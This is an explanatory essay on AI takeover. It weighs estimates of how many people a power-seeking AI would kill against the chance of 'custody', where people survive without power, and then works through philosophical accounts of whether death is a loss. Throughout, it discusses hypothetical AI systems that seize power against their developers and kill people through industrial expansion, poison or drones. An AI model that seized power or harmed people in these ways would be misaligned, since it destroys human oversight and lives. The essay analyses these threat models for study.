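# What each person would lose by being killed in an AI takeover rather than living on without power

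## The two outcomes and the three views of death

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, against their developers' intentions. None has happened, and researchers disagree about how likely one is and what would happen to the people alive at the time. The AI systems might kill them, or might leave them alive under AI control with no further say over the world's future. Humanity would lose its power either way, but the two outcomes differ greatly for each person, because someone left alive still has a life to live, perhaps a long one. How much they differ depends on what a person loses by dying, which philosophers have debated since antiquity.

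### Takeover and custody

This report takes its definition of takeover from Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The definition excludes AI systems that serve some other group of humans, and AI systems that gain power through deals with humans and largely keep those deals. The philosopher Adam Bales draws a similar line in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He defines takeover as AI systems actively seizing power, and sets aside cases where people lose power to a small human group armed with AI or to a world that has grown too complex for anyone to steer.

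Custody, the alternative to death, means that people stay alive under AI control with no power over their collective future. It may be comfortable or wretched. In Bales's terms, people suffer *disenfranchisement* when humans lose their influence over the direction of civilisation, which custody involves by definition. They suffer *domination* when AI systems hold illegitimate power over them. Custody almost certainly involves this too, at least in the sense that the AI systems could interfere whenever their goals favoured it. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the means to build a decent daily life, including food and shelter, friendships, and projects worth having. Custody need not involve incapacitation, and much of the difference between good and bad custody depends on whether it does.

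Custody could take several physical forms. The AI systems might leave the Earth intact and expand elsewhere. They might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter. Or they might scan people's brains and run the results as software, which is called uploading. According to Greenblatt, leaving the Earth intact would take the most resources, keeping living bodies in a shelter would take fewer, and running digital copies would take the fewest.

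*Quick polls on AGI doom*, an online poll of December 2025, offered respondents a finer scale of outcomes. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks.) At the grim end, an AGI keeps about a thousand people on a space station forever, or puts a thousand in a bunker while the Earth overheats, so that their descendants can repopulate it. In another scenario, it freezes people and thaws them once the planet has recovered. At the mild end, it takes control without bloodshed and prevents humans from settling space or building a competitor, and human welfare rises quickly. In the bunker scenario humanity survives but nearly everyone now alive dies, which is a good reason to ask what custody would mean for each person rather than for humanity as a whole.

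About 80% of the poll's 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is tiny and self-selected, so it is weak evidence of wider opinion. But it shows that some people who think about these scenarios treat survival without power as a different kind of outcome from death.

### Would people survive a takeover?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the basic case for expecting death in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post about an AI that is wholly indifferent to humans rather than malicious. The biosphere contains energy that such an AI could use. Even if it left the biosphere alone, it might enclose or dismantle the sun, which would freeze the Earth. People who had just built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might also build another, so leaving them free would carry a risk that killing them would remove.

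Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under the post that Soares had left out the quantities. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. Even a faint preference about human survival, for or against, would outweigh a gain that small. Christiano argued that most people and societies would be willing to spend far more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year for all of humanity) on many goals, such as preserving the environment or not killing people they mostly don't care about. He thought the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths was closer to 50% than to 99%, and that war between rival AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die.

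Based on this reasoning, Greenblatt expects about 50% of living people to die if AI takes over, and he estimates about a 25% chance of literal extinction. The 50% is an average over many scenarios, from almost no deaths to everyone dying, not a forecast that half of humanity will die.

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that if AI systems held all power and had no reason to keep humans alive, humans would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But sparing them would probably delay that growth by less than a month, and the AI systems would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could reach in the long run. A very slight motivation to spare humans would therefore be enough. It might come from training, or from trade with other parties who want humans to survive, such as aliens the AI systems meet later. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that some such motivation exists.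 Even if it does, he thinks it about 20% likely that people die anyway, because the AI systems are in too much of a hurry, are racing one another, or never act on so small a priority. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a slight motivation exists and is enough to save people. He then adjusts a little for the chance of stronger motivation and for AI systems that have no interest in fast growth, and adds two further causes of death.

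| Cause of death, given a takeover | Toll | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | About 30% of people in expectation | 15% |
| AI systems with a positive motive to kill | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people in expectation | 5% |

The last column comes to about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, Greenblatt estimates that about 35% of people die from all causes combined, which adds about 25 percentage points and brings the total chance of death to around 50%. By these estimates, a person alive at the time of a takeover has about an even chance of ending up in custody, though he adds that some fates short of death could be as bad or worse. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and the total is no more reliable than the guesses used to calculate it.

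Another argument for survival doesn't require the AI to have any motivation to spare people. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson assumes an AI that gives human welfare no weight but wants things that humans produce. If several such AIs compete and people can move between them, an AI that plunders drives its producers away. If a single patient AI rules everybody, it gets more by taking a share and leaving people able to work, as a secure autocrat does. Even an AI with no lasting stake in humanity might pay in advance for goods, since people could otherwise refuse to produce more than they need to subsist. All of this depends on human work being worth something to the AI. Soares argues in his post that a capable enough AI would take people apart once it could make a better trading partner out of the same atoms. Thompson's reasons therefore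 look strongest for the period just after a takeover, before machines can do everything that people do, whereas the argument that sparing people takes few of the AI's resources also applies later.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky reject the even odds. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call death for everyone "overwhelmingly more likely". They compare the situation to warning a friend who is about to drink poison. You shout that the friend will die, without stopping to add that a brilliant doctor might keep them alive but paralyzed.

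Soares and Yudkowsky argue against slight motivation in a companion piece, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They say an AI with millions of preferences, one of which favours free people getting what they want, would not necessarily set aside a millionth of its resources and leave people in peace, because its other preferences would distort that one. Humans who love nature might still remove its parasites, and an AI that favoured preserving humans might alter them too. The AI could also satisfy such a preference in many ways. It might build a small habitable world and grant every wish on it, including spiteful ones, or hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might digitise everyone's brain and leave the copies to themselves, until some of them became permanent dictators. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations, not predictions,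 since they doubt that events would ever start down this path.

This is a good reason to lower Greenblatt's 70%, but a weaker reason to think death is almost certain, because several of the examples are cases of custody. A person on the small world full of granted wishes is alive, under AI control, and possibly miserable. The list mostly supports pessimism about how good custody would be. Some of the disagreement is also about what "survival" means. In the exchange with Christiano, Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he did not count an "optimized" replica of humanity as survival. (Greenblatt, too, counts some drastic alterations of a person as death.) The main substantive question is whether a weak preference for human survival, if one arises, would apply to the people actually alive and leave them recognisably themselves.

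*John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a set of posts from the first half of 2026, gives a more recent and higher estimate than Greenblatt's, about 89% expected fatalities given a takeover. Levin expects either very few deaths or nearly total ones, because people who saw the oceans begin to boil would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board and few fall in between. His overall forecast gives 29% to extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, 8% to a death toll between 1% and 99%, and 63% to a toll under 1%. These numbers yield 89% if the whole 63% is cases without a takeover and half the people die in the middle group, since (29 + 4) / (29 + 8) = 0.89. If that is the calculation, it leaves out takeovers that spare almost everyone, and the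 89% is too high to the extent that such takeovers are possible.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. This is the overall chance of extinction, not the chance of extinction if AI takes over. It is consistent with both a 44% chance of takeover that leads to extinction a quarter of the time and an 11% chance of takeover that nearly always does. Estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, are even harder to use. As Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the loss of human control, so custody may count as doom. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave 10–20% in August and said that anyone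 who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

This is enough to make custody worth comparing with death, though it doesn't establish how likely custody is. The comparison takes both outcomes as given, so its result doesn't depend on their probabilities.

### What one person loses

Greenblatt thinks that moderate disagreement over the death toll should not much change what anyone does about AI, and Soares has said that the fate of the survivors matters little compared with the loss of the wider universe. One commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care far more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls the galaxies. Soares replied that people say this but would probably change their minds on reflection. Whoever is right, the commenter's concern points to a separate question, which is how much each existing person would lose by being killed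 rather than kept in custody. That loss does not include future generations who never come to exist or the squandered potential of human civilisation, however much those matter for other reasons.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a 30-year-old would live another 50 years in custody, and assume for now that each of those years would be about as good as an ordinary good year today. Three views of death differ on what this person would lose if the AI systems killed them instead.

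On the *life comparative account*, the loss is the value of the whole life that ends at 80 minus the value of the whole life that ends at 30. The first 30 years are the same in both, so the loss is 50 good years. This is the simplest of the deprivation accounts, on which death is bad for the person who dies because it takes away good years they would have had.

The *time-relative interest account*, which the philosopher Jeff McMahan introduced in *The Ethics of Killing*, is also a deprivation account. It discounts each future good according to how strongly the person at the time of death is connected, through memories, intentions, beliefs and character, to the later self who would have enjoyed it. The blog post *Stacking time-relative interests* (2019) explains that an early embryo has no psychology, so it has no such connection to the adult it might become and loses nothing by dying. McMahan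 argues in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* that death is usually a greater misfortune for a young adult than for a newborn. The 30-year-old has strong ties to the self of next year and probably weaker ones to the self of 80, so the loss is less than 50 good years, by an amount that depends on how fast the ties weaken.

On the *Epicurean view*, the loss is zero. Epicurus held that being dead cannot be bad for the person who has died, roughly because nobody is left for it to be bad for. This view denies what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the harm thesis, the claim that death can harm the person who dies. Most work on measuring the loss assumes that the thesis is true, and McMahan argues for it in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988).

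Anyone measuring the loss therefore has to decide first whether death is a loss at all, and then choose the baseline, which is the outcome to compare with death. The next steps are to estimate how long life in custody would last and how good it would be, and to set a weight for psychological connection, which custody could itself weaken if the AI systems altered people's minds. Adding up the losses across people of different ages makes sense only after these steps.

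## Deciding whether death is a loss at all

If Epicurus was right, a 30-year-old whom AI systems kill in a takeover loses nothing, so there is no loss to measure in the later steps. Few people believe this, but the argument is short, and its critics disagree about which of its steps is wrong. If death takes nothing away from a person, it is also hard to explain how staying alive in custody could be better than being killed.

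### The argument from experience

Epicurus wrote that good and evil lie in sensation, that death ends sensation, and that death is never present while we are. In *Goodness is reducible to betterness* (1993), the philosopher John Broome finds two arguments in these remarks, one about experience and one about time.

Stephen Rosenbaum (1986), in *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, defends Epicurus by setting out the reasoning as an explicit proof. He first separates three things that people call "death". Dying is a process that happens within a life and may hurt. Death proper is the moment when a person becomes dead. Being dead is the condition that follows, and the proof concerns only this. Slightly condensed, it runs:

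1. Nothing is bad for a person unless that person is able, at some point, to experience it.
2. A person can experience a state of affairs only if it begins before the person's death.
3. Being dead does not begin before the person's death.
4. So nobody can experience being dead, and being dead is not bad for the person who is dead.

Premise 3 is true by definition. Rosenbaum supports premise 2 by pointing out that people can experience only what can affect them, and that effects come after their causes. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 1, which he supports with the case of someone who has never been able to hear and never will. A terrible performance of a Mozart symphony cannot be bad for this person, apparently because the person cannot experience it. The dead cannot experience anything, so by the same principle nothing is bad for them.

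But if the performance were superb, the deaf person would be missing something good, and it would be much less obvious that nothing bad had happened. Defenders of the deprivation account hold that death keeps good things from people, not that it is like an ugly noise, so Rosenbaum's example doesn't test their claim.

Broome imagines that you win a lottery, but because of a computer glitch you never find out and never receive the prize. The glitch causes you no pain, but if the prize would have given you pleasure, the glitch is bad for you, even if pleasure and pain are all that matter. Broome concludes that the argument from sensation is "trivially mistaken". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) makes a similar point about an anaesthetic, which is good for a patient before surgery because it prevents suffering, but bad for someone who sleeps through a joyful occasion because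 of it.

That seems right about the argument as Epicurus put it, but Rosenbaum has a reply. Premise 1 requires only that a person *can* experience the bad thing, and the lottery winner is still alive and could learn of the glitch and be upset by it. Rosenbaum makes the same reply to Thomas Nagel, whose 1970 essay "Death" revived the modern debate. Nagel had pointed out that friends can betray you without your knowing, and Rosenbaum answers that you could still come to feel the effects. Death differs from the glitch and the betrayal because the victim no longer exists, so the dispute is over whether something can be bad for a person who no longer exists.

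### Existence and experience

McMahan argues in his 1988 article that people conflate three principles. The *existence requirement* is that a person can suffer a misfortune only if they exist when it occurs. The *narrow experience requirement* is that an event can be bad for a person only if they experience it as bad. The *wide experience requirement* is that an event can be bad for a person only if it affects their conscious experience in some way.

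Death fails the narrow requirement, but it meets the wide one because it cuts experience short. So someone who thinks that only conscious experience matters to a person can still count the killing of the 30-year-old as a loss, because it takes away fifty years of experience.

McMahan distinguishes the existence requirement from the narrow experience requirement with the case of a man on holiday on a remote island. On Friday, the man's life's work collapses back home. The news cannot reach the island until Monday, and a shark kills him on Sunday. He suffered no misfortune under the narrow experience requirement, because he never knew about the collapse. He could have suffered one under the existence requirement, because he was alive on Friday. Many people think the collapse was a misfortune for him, and for them the case counts against the narrow experience requirement. It does not count against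 the existence requirement, which McMahan thinks the Epicurean argument depends on.

He then supposes that the work collapses shortly after the shark attack instead of shortly before. The existence requirement now implies that the man suffered no misfortune at all. It is hard to believe that so much depends on a short interval in which he would not have learned of the collapse either way. A takeover could produce the same odd result on a large scale. Under the requirement, if AI systems demolished everything people had worked for, this could be a misfortune for those people if they were killed an hour later, but not if they were killed first.

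McMahan also thinks death itself is a sufficient counterexample to the existence requirement. The requirement holds in ordinary cases, since nobody can have a toothache without existing, but he sees no reason to extend it to the one event that ends the victim's existence. He adds that we should give up a conviction as firm as the belief that death is bad only for a theoretical principle that is more compelling. Rosenbaum would reject that test. Epicurus thought common sense caused needless misery and set out to correct it, so Rosenbaum thinks philosophers should not treat it as beyond correction. This is a fair reply to the appeal to conviction, but it does not answer the island case, where the existence requirement gives an odd result about something other than death.

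If we give up the requirement and accept that people can suffer misfortunes when they no longer exist, then events long after their deaths, such as unjust neglect of their work, can apparently be bad for them too. McMahan sees one way to avoid this, which is to keep the wide experience requirement. Under that requirement, death can be bad for people because it makes a difference to their experience, while later neglect cannot. Anyone measuring what people killed in a takeover lose has to decide whether to keep the wide requirement, because that settles whether the later ruin of their projects is a further loss to them, in addition to the lost years of life.

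### When is the person worse off?

Broome regards the argument about time as the real puzzle. If the killing makes the 30-year-old worse off, it seems there should be a time when they are worse off. But before the killing they are alive and well, and afterwards they no longer exist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses when death might harm the person who dies. The harm might occur during dying, which is true of pain but not of lost years. It might occur before death, since George Pitcher suggested that a death some months away may already be thwarting a desire you have now. Or it might occur afterwards, during the years the person would have been enjoying, as Neil Feit and Ben Bradley hold. This last answer fits the anaesthetic case, since a patient who sleeps through a party is worse off while the party is going on. But the patient still exists and has some level of well-being,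 whereas a dead person, like a block of concrete, has no level at all, not even zero.

There is probably no time at which a person suffers the loss of death, and there doesn't need to be one. In *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, Broome compares a death to an editor cutting the last chapter, 6,000 words long, from a book. The book is 6,000 words shorter, though none of the remaining pages has lost a word. You measure the cut by comparing the whole published book with the whole book as it would have been, and you measure what someone loses by dying by comparing two whole lives in the same way. For the 30-year-old, the difference is 50 good years.

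This comparison also answers Rosenbaum's objection to calling death a loss. In ordinary losses, he says, you have something and later exist without it, as when creditors take your business. Broome agrees that death is not a loss of that kind. Admiral Nelson lost his right arm at Tenerife, because he lived on without it. When he was killed at Trafalgar, he did not lose his left arm, because he no longer existed to be without it. He did lose the rest of the longer life he would otherwise have had, and that loss does not require him to exist afterwards.

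Harry Silverstein objected that any such comparison needs a value for the time when the person is dead, and Epicureans deny that this time has one. Wareham, in *Deprivation and the See-saw of Death*, answers with Fred Feldman's proposal to compare the person's actual life with the longer life they would have had. If the actual life contains 70 units of good and the longer one would have contained 100, death deprives the person of 30 units, and we don't need to assign a value to the years after death. Entering 0 in a spreadsheet for each year after the killing gives the right total, but the 0 means only that the life contains nothing further, not that the dead person is at the neutral point (the level at which living on is neither good nor bad).

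*Don't Fear the Reaper*, an Epicurean treatment of death and injustice, challenges those who think death is a harm to say who the victim is, what the harm is and when it takes place. If we compare whole lives, the victim is the person who lived for 30 years and the harm is having a shorter and less good life, but there is no time at which the harm takes place. The remaining disagreement is over whether that is acceptable, since Epicureans hold that a harm that happens at no time is not a harm. Broome thinks this assumption is appealing because pleasures and pains all happen at particular times, but that harm is a comparison, which need not happen at any particular time.

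### The years before birth

Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, argued that nobody should mind not existing after death, because it will be no different from not existing before birth, which nobody minds.

This is awkward for the life comparative account, which counts good years equally whether they come at the start or the end of a life. In his *Foreword* to *Saving People from the Harm of Death*, McMahan imagines someone who dies at 70 but could have begun to exist ten years earlier and so lived for 80 years. If the longer life would have been better, the account implies that starting late was bad for this person in the same way that dying ten years early would be.

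Nagel answered that nobody could have been born much earlier, because anyone born then would have been someone else. Rosenbaum replies that if the time of birth is essential to who we are, the time of death should be too. This doesn't seem to follow, because a person already exists at 30, and we can imagine that same person living for a longer or shorter time. Before birth, there is no person yet whose life we can imagine extending backwards. Nagel's claim does have exceptions, since an embryo frozen for twenty years could have been born twenty years sooner.

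Anthony Brueckner and John Martin Fischer have a more promising reply, which Cyr defends in *Death's Badness and Time-Relativity*. In their example, you wake up in a hospital that is testing a drug that gives an hour of intense pleasure and then erases the memory of it. The nurse isn't sure whether you took it yesterday or will take it tomorrow, and you hope it's tomorrow. Brueckner and Fischer hold that this preference is rational. Death is bad when it deprives people of future goods that it is rational for them to care about, while a late birth deprives them only of past goods. Jens Johansson objected that if you had been born earlier, it would have been rational for you to care about the extra pleasures then. Brueckner and Fischer answer that we have to judge from the person's actual position in time, when those earlier years are already past.

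People may be right to care more about the future than the past, though Derek Parfit thought this bias was unfortunate and that people would fear death less without it. The comparison between killing and custody doesn't depend on whether the bias is justified. The 30-year-old has the same birth date and the same past in both cases, and only the date of death differs. A defender of the life comparative account can concede to Lucretius that a late birth deprives people of good years. That might change what people regret, but the difference between dying at 30 and dying at 80 would still be 50 years.

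### If death is not bad, living on can still be good

McMahan rejects the Epicurean argument, but he offers a fallback, which he calls the reconciliation strategy, for readers who do not. Most people think it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be utterly miserable, and the most likely explanation is that existing would be bad for that person. It would then be arbitrary to deny that existing can be good for someone whose life is worth living. The same holds for continuing to exist. If you could have died five years ago but have lived well since, those years were good for you, and it is clear who benefited from them. Living on can therefore be good for a person even if dying would not have been bad for that person.

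An Epicurean can deny that living on is good for a person by appealing to what McMahan, following Jan Narveson, calls the Comparative View. On this view, if something is good for a person, the alternative must be worse for that person, unless it is at least as good. So if death cannot be worse for someone than living on, living on cannot be good for them. McMahan accepts the principle for ordinary choices, where the person exists either way, but he sees no reason to apply it when one alternative is not existing. This lets him say that death is bad in a "quasi-impersonal" way, because it prevents something that would have been good for a particular person, even though it is not bad *for* that person. He thinks this is enough to explain why killing is wrong and why it is not irrational to fear death.

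Broome would reject the separation between what is good for her and what is better for her. He argues that goodness reduces to betterness, so "it is good for her to go on living" just means that it is better for her than dying now. If so, dying now is worse for her, and the fallback becomes the ordinary deprivation account. McMahan's exception also doesn't seem to fit death, because the 30-year-old exists in both outcomes, for 30 years in one and 80 in the other, whereas someone who might never be conceived exists in only one.

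Broome thinks it makes no sense to say that existing is better for a person than never having existed. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, are less sure that such comparisons are impossible. The usual argument against them starts from the metaphysical claim that merely possible people have no standing at all. Greaves and Cusbert object that this argument would also imply that no world is better than any other for anybody. If metaphysics does not rule out comparing existence with never having existed, it is hard to see how it could rule out comparing two possible futures of a person who has already reached 30.

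Several modern defenders of Epicurus accept that death can be less good than living on. Aaron Smuts called his defence "Less Good but not Bad", and it is the starting point of a blog series, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is Death Bad or Just Less Good?* (2012). In *Good to Die*, Ebert works within an Epicurean framework and concludes that death is almost always good for the one who dies, yet often less good than not dying. A comparison of killing with custody requires only that death be less good. These philosophers would object to calling the 50 years a harm, but they have no obvious reason to reject the number.

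In *Epicurus on pleasure, a complete life, and death*, Alex Voorhoeve (2018) uses an Epicurean idea of a complete life to explain how pleasure can be good while death is nothing to us. Even if someone whose life is complete loses nothing by dying, a takeover would also kill many people, including children, whose lives were far from complete.

Another reason to be careful with the word "harm" comes from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which someone decides to give you a winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke before handing it over. Your life is much worse than it would have been, but it sounds odd to say that the stroke harmed you. Years in custody might seem like a similar gift, from AI systems that could have kept everything for themselves. Perhaps people who miss such a gift suffer no harm in the ordinary sense. They would still have shorter and worse lives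 than they would have had in custody, and Broome holds that once we have said which outcomes are better and which are worse, we have left out no significant fact. We would still have to choose separately which alternative to compare death with.

### Killing and custody on each view

The same illustrative person is 30 and, if not killed, would have 50 ordinary good years ahead in custody. If the killing is slow or people see it coming, we also assume, for illustration, that the fear and pain together are as bad as half an ordinary good year is good.

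| View | Painless killing | Killing with fear and pain | Good custody compared with painless death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-life comparison | Worse by 50 good years | Worse by 50.5 good years | Better for the person |
| McMahan's fallback | Not bad for the person, but prevents 50 good years | The same, plus suffering equal to half a good year | Good for the person, and death is less good |
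| Strict Epicurean view | No loss | Suffering equal to half a good year | No better for the person |

The time-relative interest account belongs in the first row as far as this step goes, though with a smaller loss.

A strict Epicurean can still object to some of what happens in a takeover. Hunger, humiliation and pain in custody are bad because living people experience them. So is dread. People who know that the AI systems could kill them at any time might live with it for decades, and it would be bad for them even if death were not. But on this view, 50 comfortable years in custody are no better for anyone than a painless death. If we count only what is bad for people, one toothache in those 50 years makes custody the worse outcome.

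Epicureans can avoid that last result by refusing to compare life with death in either direction, but then they cannot say that death would be a release for someone in agony. *Is it Possible to Be Better Off Dead?* examines this problem in the debate over physician-assisted suicide. If death cannot be bad for people because they no longer exist, it seems that it cannot benefit them either. People held in wretched custody might beg the AI systems to kill them, and a strict Epicurean would have to say that death could not benefit them.

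On every view, fear and pain in dying count, but they are easy to overcount. Broome points out that dying may be dreadful whether it comes early or late, so it is not part of what a person loses by having a life cut short. People in custody will also die eventually, so the half-year in the table should cover only the suffering beyond what the person would have gone through when dying at 80. That extra suffering would be close to zero if the AI systems killed everyone suddenly in their sleep, and it could be large if people watched the oceans begin to boil.

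#### When nobody survives

Epicureans usually answer the complaint that their view makes killing harmless by saying that killing harms other people. Rosenbaum notes that his conclusion allows a person's being dead to be bad for others. Plant, McGuire and Dupret make the same allowance in describing Epicureanism in *The elephant in the bednet*, a report on how to compare charities that extend lives with charities that improve them. In an ordinary murder the harm to others is considerable, since the victim's family grieves and the neighbours are afraid.

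A strict Epicurean can say that killing is bad because it harms other people, but this explanation fails when there is nobody else. An article on the website Biostasis makes this objection with the example of one victim who is killed instantly and has no one to mourn them. A takeover that kills everyone at once is the same case with billions of victims, because it leaves no orphans or frightened neighbours. If the deaths are spread over weeks, people grieve for those who die before them, and a strict Epicurean counts that grief, but it ends when they die too.

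A strict Epicurean count of harms leads to a stranger result when AI systems kill only some people. If they painlessly killed half of humanity in an instant and kept the other half in custody, billions of survivors would mourn for years. Nobody would mourn if they killed everyone in the same way, so total killing would count as the milder outcome. An Epicurean could reply that the survivors' good years outweigh their grief, but that reply counts good years in custody in favour of survival, which the strict view rules out. The objection from mourning is stronger than the bare conviction that death is bad because it relies only on harms that Epicureans recognise.

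### Errors from mixing the views

The most common mistake is to take one number from each view. Someone enters 0 for the killing, reasoning that death is not bad for the dead, and then 50 for custody, reasoning that it saves 50 good years. On the strict Epicurean view, custody gets no credit for the years it saves, so the 50 is wrong. On the deprivation account, the killing is already a loss of 50 years, so the 0 is wrong. The gap between the two entries matches the deprivation account, so the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody quotes the 0 by itself to argue that killing people adds nothing to the harm of taking their power away.

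McMahan's fallback permits that pair of entries, but only for someone who openly gives up the Comparative View. It does not permit the inference from the 0, because on the fallback, killing still prevents 50 years that would have been good for the person, and that is a reason against it.

Another mistake is to count the same years twice, scoring death as minus 50 and custody as plus 50, which makes the outcomes look 100 years apart. As Broome says, what is good about living is exactly what is bad about dying. An 80-year life is only 50 years longer than a 30-year life.

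People also treat advice about how to feel about death as if it settled whether death is a loss. Epicurus may have meant only that we should not mind dying. Broome takes this possibility seriously, since perhaps a person should care at each moment only about what is happening then, and death never happens in anyone's present. Someone who managed to live like that might face a takeover calmly, but being killed would still make their life 50 years shorter.

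Being unsure which view is right is different from mixing them. Suppose someone gives the strict Epicurean view a 10% chance of being correct and the life comparative account a 90% chance. One could average their answers, 0 and 50 years, weighted by those chances, which gives an expected loss of 45 good years from painless killing. Philosophers dispute whether averaging across theories of value makes sense, but each number averaged at least comes from a single consistent view. By this method, even someone who gave each view a 50% chance would put the loss at 25 good years.

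## Choosing what death is compared with

The 30-year-old's loss has been 50 good years so far because the example assumes that this person would otherwise have lived to 80. To measure what a woman lost in a real death, we have to know what would have happened if she had not died when she did. She might have recovered from her illness, never caught it, or lingered for another week, among many other possibilities. Each gives a different baseline, and so a different loss. A takeover adds two complications. An AI able to kill everyone could probably do it in more than one way, and we can compare the same killing either with custody or with a world where no takeover happened.

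### Unlimited possible goods

Nagel compared death with continued life of no fixed length, which is about the highest baseline possible. Most people regard Keats's death at 24 as tragic, but not Tolstoy's at 82. Nagel agreed that Keats lost more, since he missed many years that Tolstoy had, but thought Tolstoy's loss might still be terrible. Seen from outside, humans have a natural lifespan of about a hundred years, but Nagel thought people experience their own future as open-ended, so death at any age cuts off "indefinitely extensive possible goods". He didn't think the loss was any less bad because everyone dies. If we were all inevitably going to die in six months of agony, the inevitability wouldn't make the agony less unpleasant, and he asked why a deprivation should be different. He was less sure how far to extend the comparison. Blindness is no misfortune for a mole, so a limit that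 is normal for a species may not be one either, and he thought that missing a possibility must stop counting as a misfortune once the possibility is remote enough.

McMahan objected in 1988 that if the goods we lose are unlimited, everyone's loss is infinite, which makes it hard to explain why dying at 30 is usually worse than dying at 80. There is also no reason to consider only pleasant futures. We can just as easily imagine that Tolstoy would have spent another century in misery, in which case his death would seem good for him. McMahan proposed comparing a death with what would in fact have happened without it, which is normally some more years of life and then death from another cause. Where several futures were possible, he would weight the goods in each future by its probability. He accepted that we are all unfortunate to be subject to ageing, disease and injury, but he attributed this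 misfortune to those evils as a whole rather than to any single death.

Nagel's baseline would not help compare killing with custody. Someone killed in the takeover and someone who died at 80 after a comfortable life in custody would both miss an unlimited number of possible goods, and the difference between two infinite losses is undefined.

### Mort, Joe and the cavalry officer

McMahan's own baseline depends on knowing what would have happened, and he used three cases to show how slippery that is.

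Mort, aged 30, dies of cancer, and the immediate cause is a haemorrhage. Without the haemorrhage, the cancer would have killed him within days, perhaps painfully, so he lost almost nothing by dying then and may even have benefited. Without the cancer, he would have lived for decades more. Both statements are true, but McMahan wanted a single overall verdict on how bad the death was. He called the difficulty of reaching one "the problem of specifying the antecedent", where the antecedent is the "if" part of "if he had not died".

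In the second case, a bus runs over two men. Schmoe has just turned 30 and is healthy. Joe is 29 and a half, and the autopsy finds a symptomless disease that would have killed him within two months. McMahan concludes that the bus took at most two months from Joe and decades from Schmoe. If you had known about the disease and could pull only one of them out of the way, it would have been better to pull Schmoe. But if the disease had killed Joe two months later, everyone would have said that he died tragically young, so it seems odd that dying even younger could be less bad. McMahan answers that Joe did suffer a terrible misfortune, but that it consisted of two facts together, that the bus killed him and that the disease would soon have done so anyway.

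The third case seems to call for the opposite verdict. A soldier, Ivan, shoots and kills a young officer during the charge of the Light Brigade. If Ivan had missed, another soldier, Boris, would have killed the officer a few seconds later. By the reasoning used for Joe, Ivan's bullet took only seconds of life from the officer. McMahan thinks we can't accept that, so he has to explain why we should ignore Boris's bullet but not Joe's disease.

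He proposes that the two bullets belong to one causal sequence, while the bus and the disease belong to two. He starts from the immediate cause of death, traces its causes back step by step, and calls the whole chain the *transitive cause*. We then imagine a world with the same laws of nature but without the chain or anything that could not have happened without it, and see how the person's life goes. Removing the chain behind Ivan's shot removes the battle and the Crimean War, so Boris is no longer a threat, and the officer's death deprived him of many years. Removing the chain behind the bus accident leaves Joe with his disease. Removing the chain behind Mort's death means he never gets cancer, so his death was a tragedy after all.

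These are the answers most people would want, but the method depends on a distinction between causes and background conditions. The war has to count as a cause of the officer's death, while Ivan's birth and the oxygen he breathed have to count only as background. McMahan says he has no analysis of this distinction and relies on intuition. He also describes a woman, Genette, who dies of a genetic condition without which she would never have existed, so removing the cause of her death would remove her too. One repair he suggests is to leave the condition in place and imagine only that something suppressed its effects.

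### An AI with a second weapon

Suppose an AI kills everyone by releasing poison in every town, and it has armed drones in position that would have killed the same people a few seconds later. If we compare each victim's death with what would have happened without the poison, each lost only a few seconds of life. This naive comparison implies that an AI could make killing eight billion people almost harmless to them by keeping a second weapon ready.

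McMahan's method avoids that result. The poison and the drones both come from the AI's plan to kill everyone, so removing the plan removes both. But the plan had causes of its own, including the takeover and perhaps the decision to build the AI. If the method removes the Crimean War in the officer's case, it presumably removes the takeover in this one. It therefore compares the 30-year-old's death with a free life in a world that was never taken over. It is reasonable to want that comparison, but it includes what the person lost with humanity's power, so it can't show how much worse killing is than custody. For some victims, the method gives no clear answer. If a child's parents met while working at the company that built the AI, the child might never have existed, like Genette, without the events that led to the killing.

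Now suppose the drones belong to a rival AI that a different company built and that had independently decided to kill everyone. The drones are then like Joe's disease. If we remove the chain of events behind the poison, the drones remain, so the loss is again only a few seconds. It would be hard to explain to the victims why it matters so much who owns the drones. It might also be unclear whether the two threats were independent, since both could have resulted from the same race to build more powerful AI.

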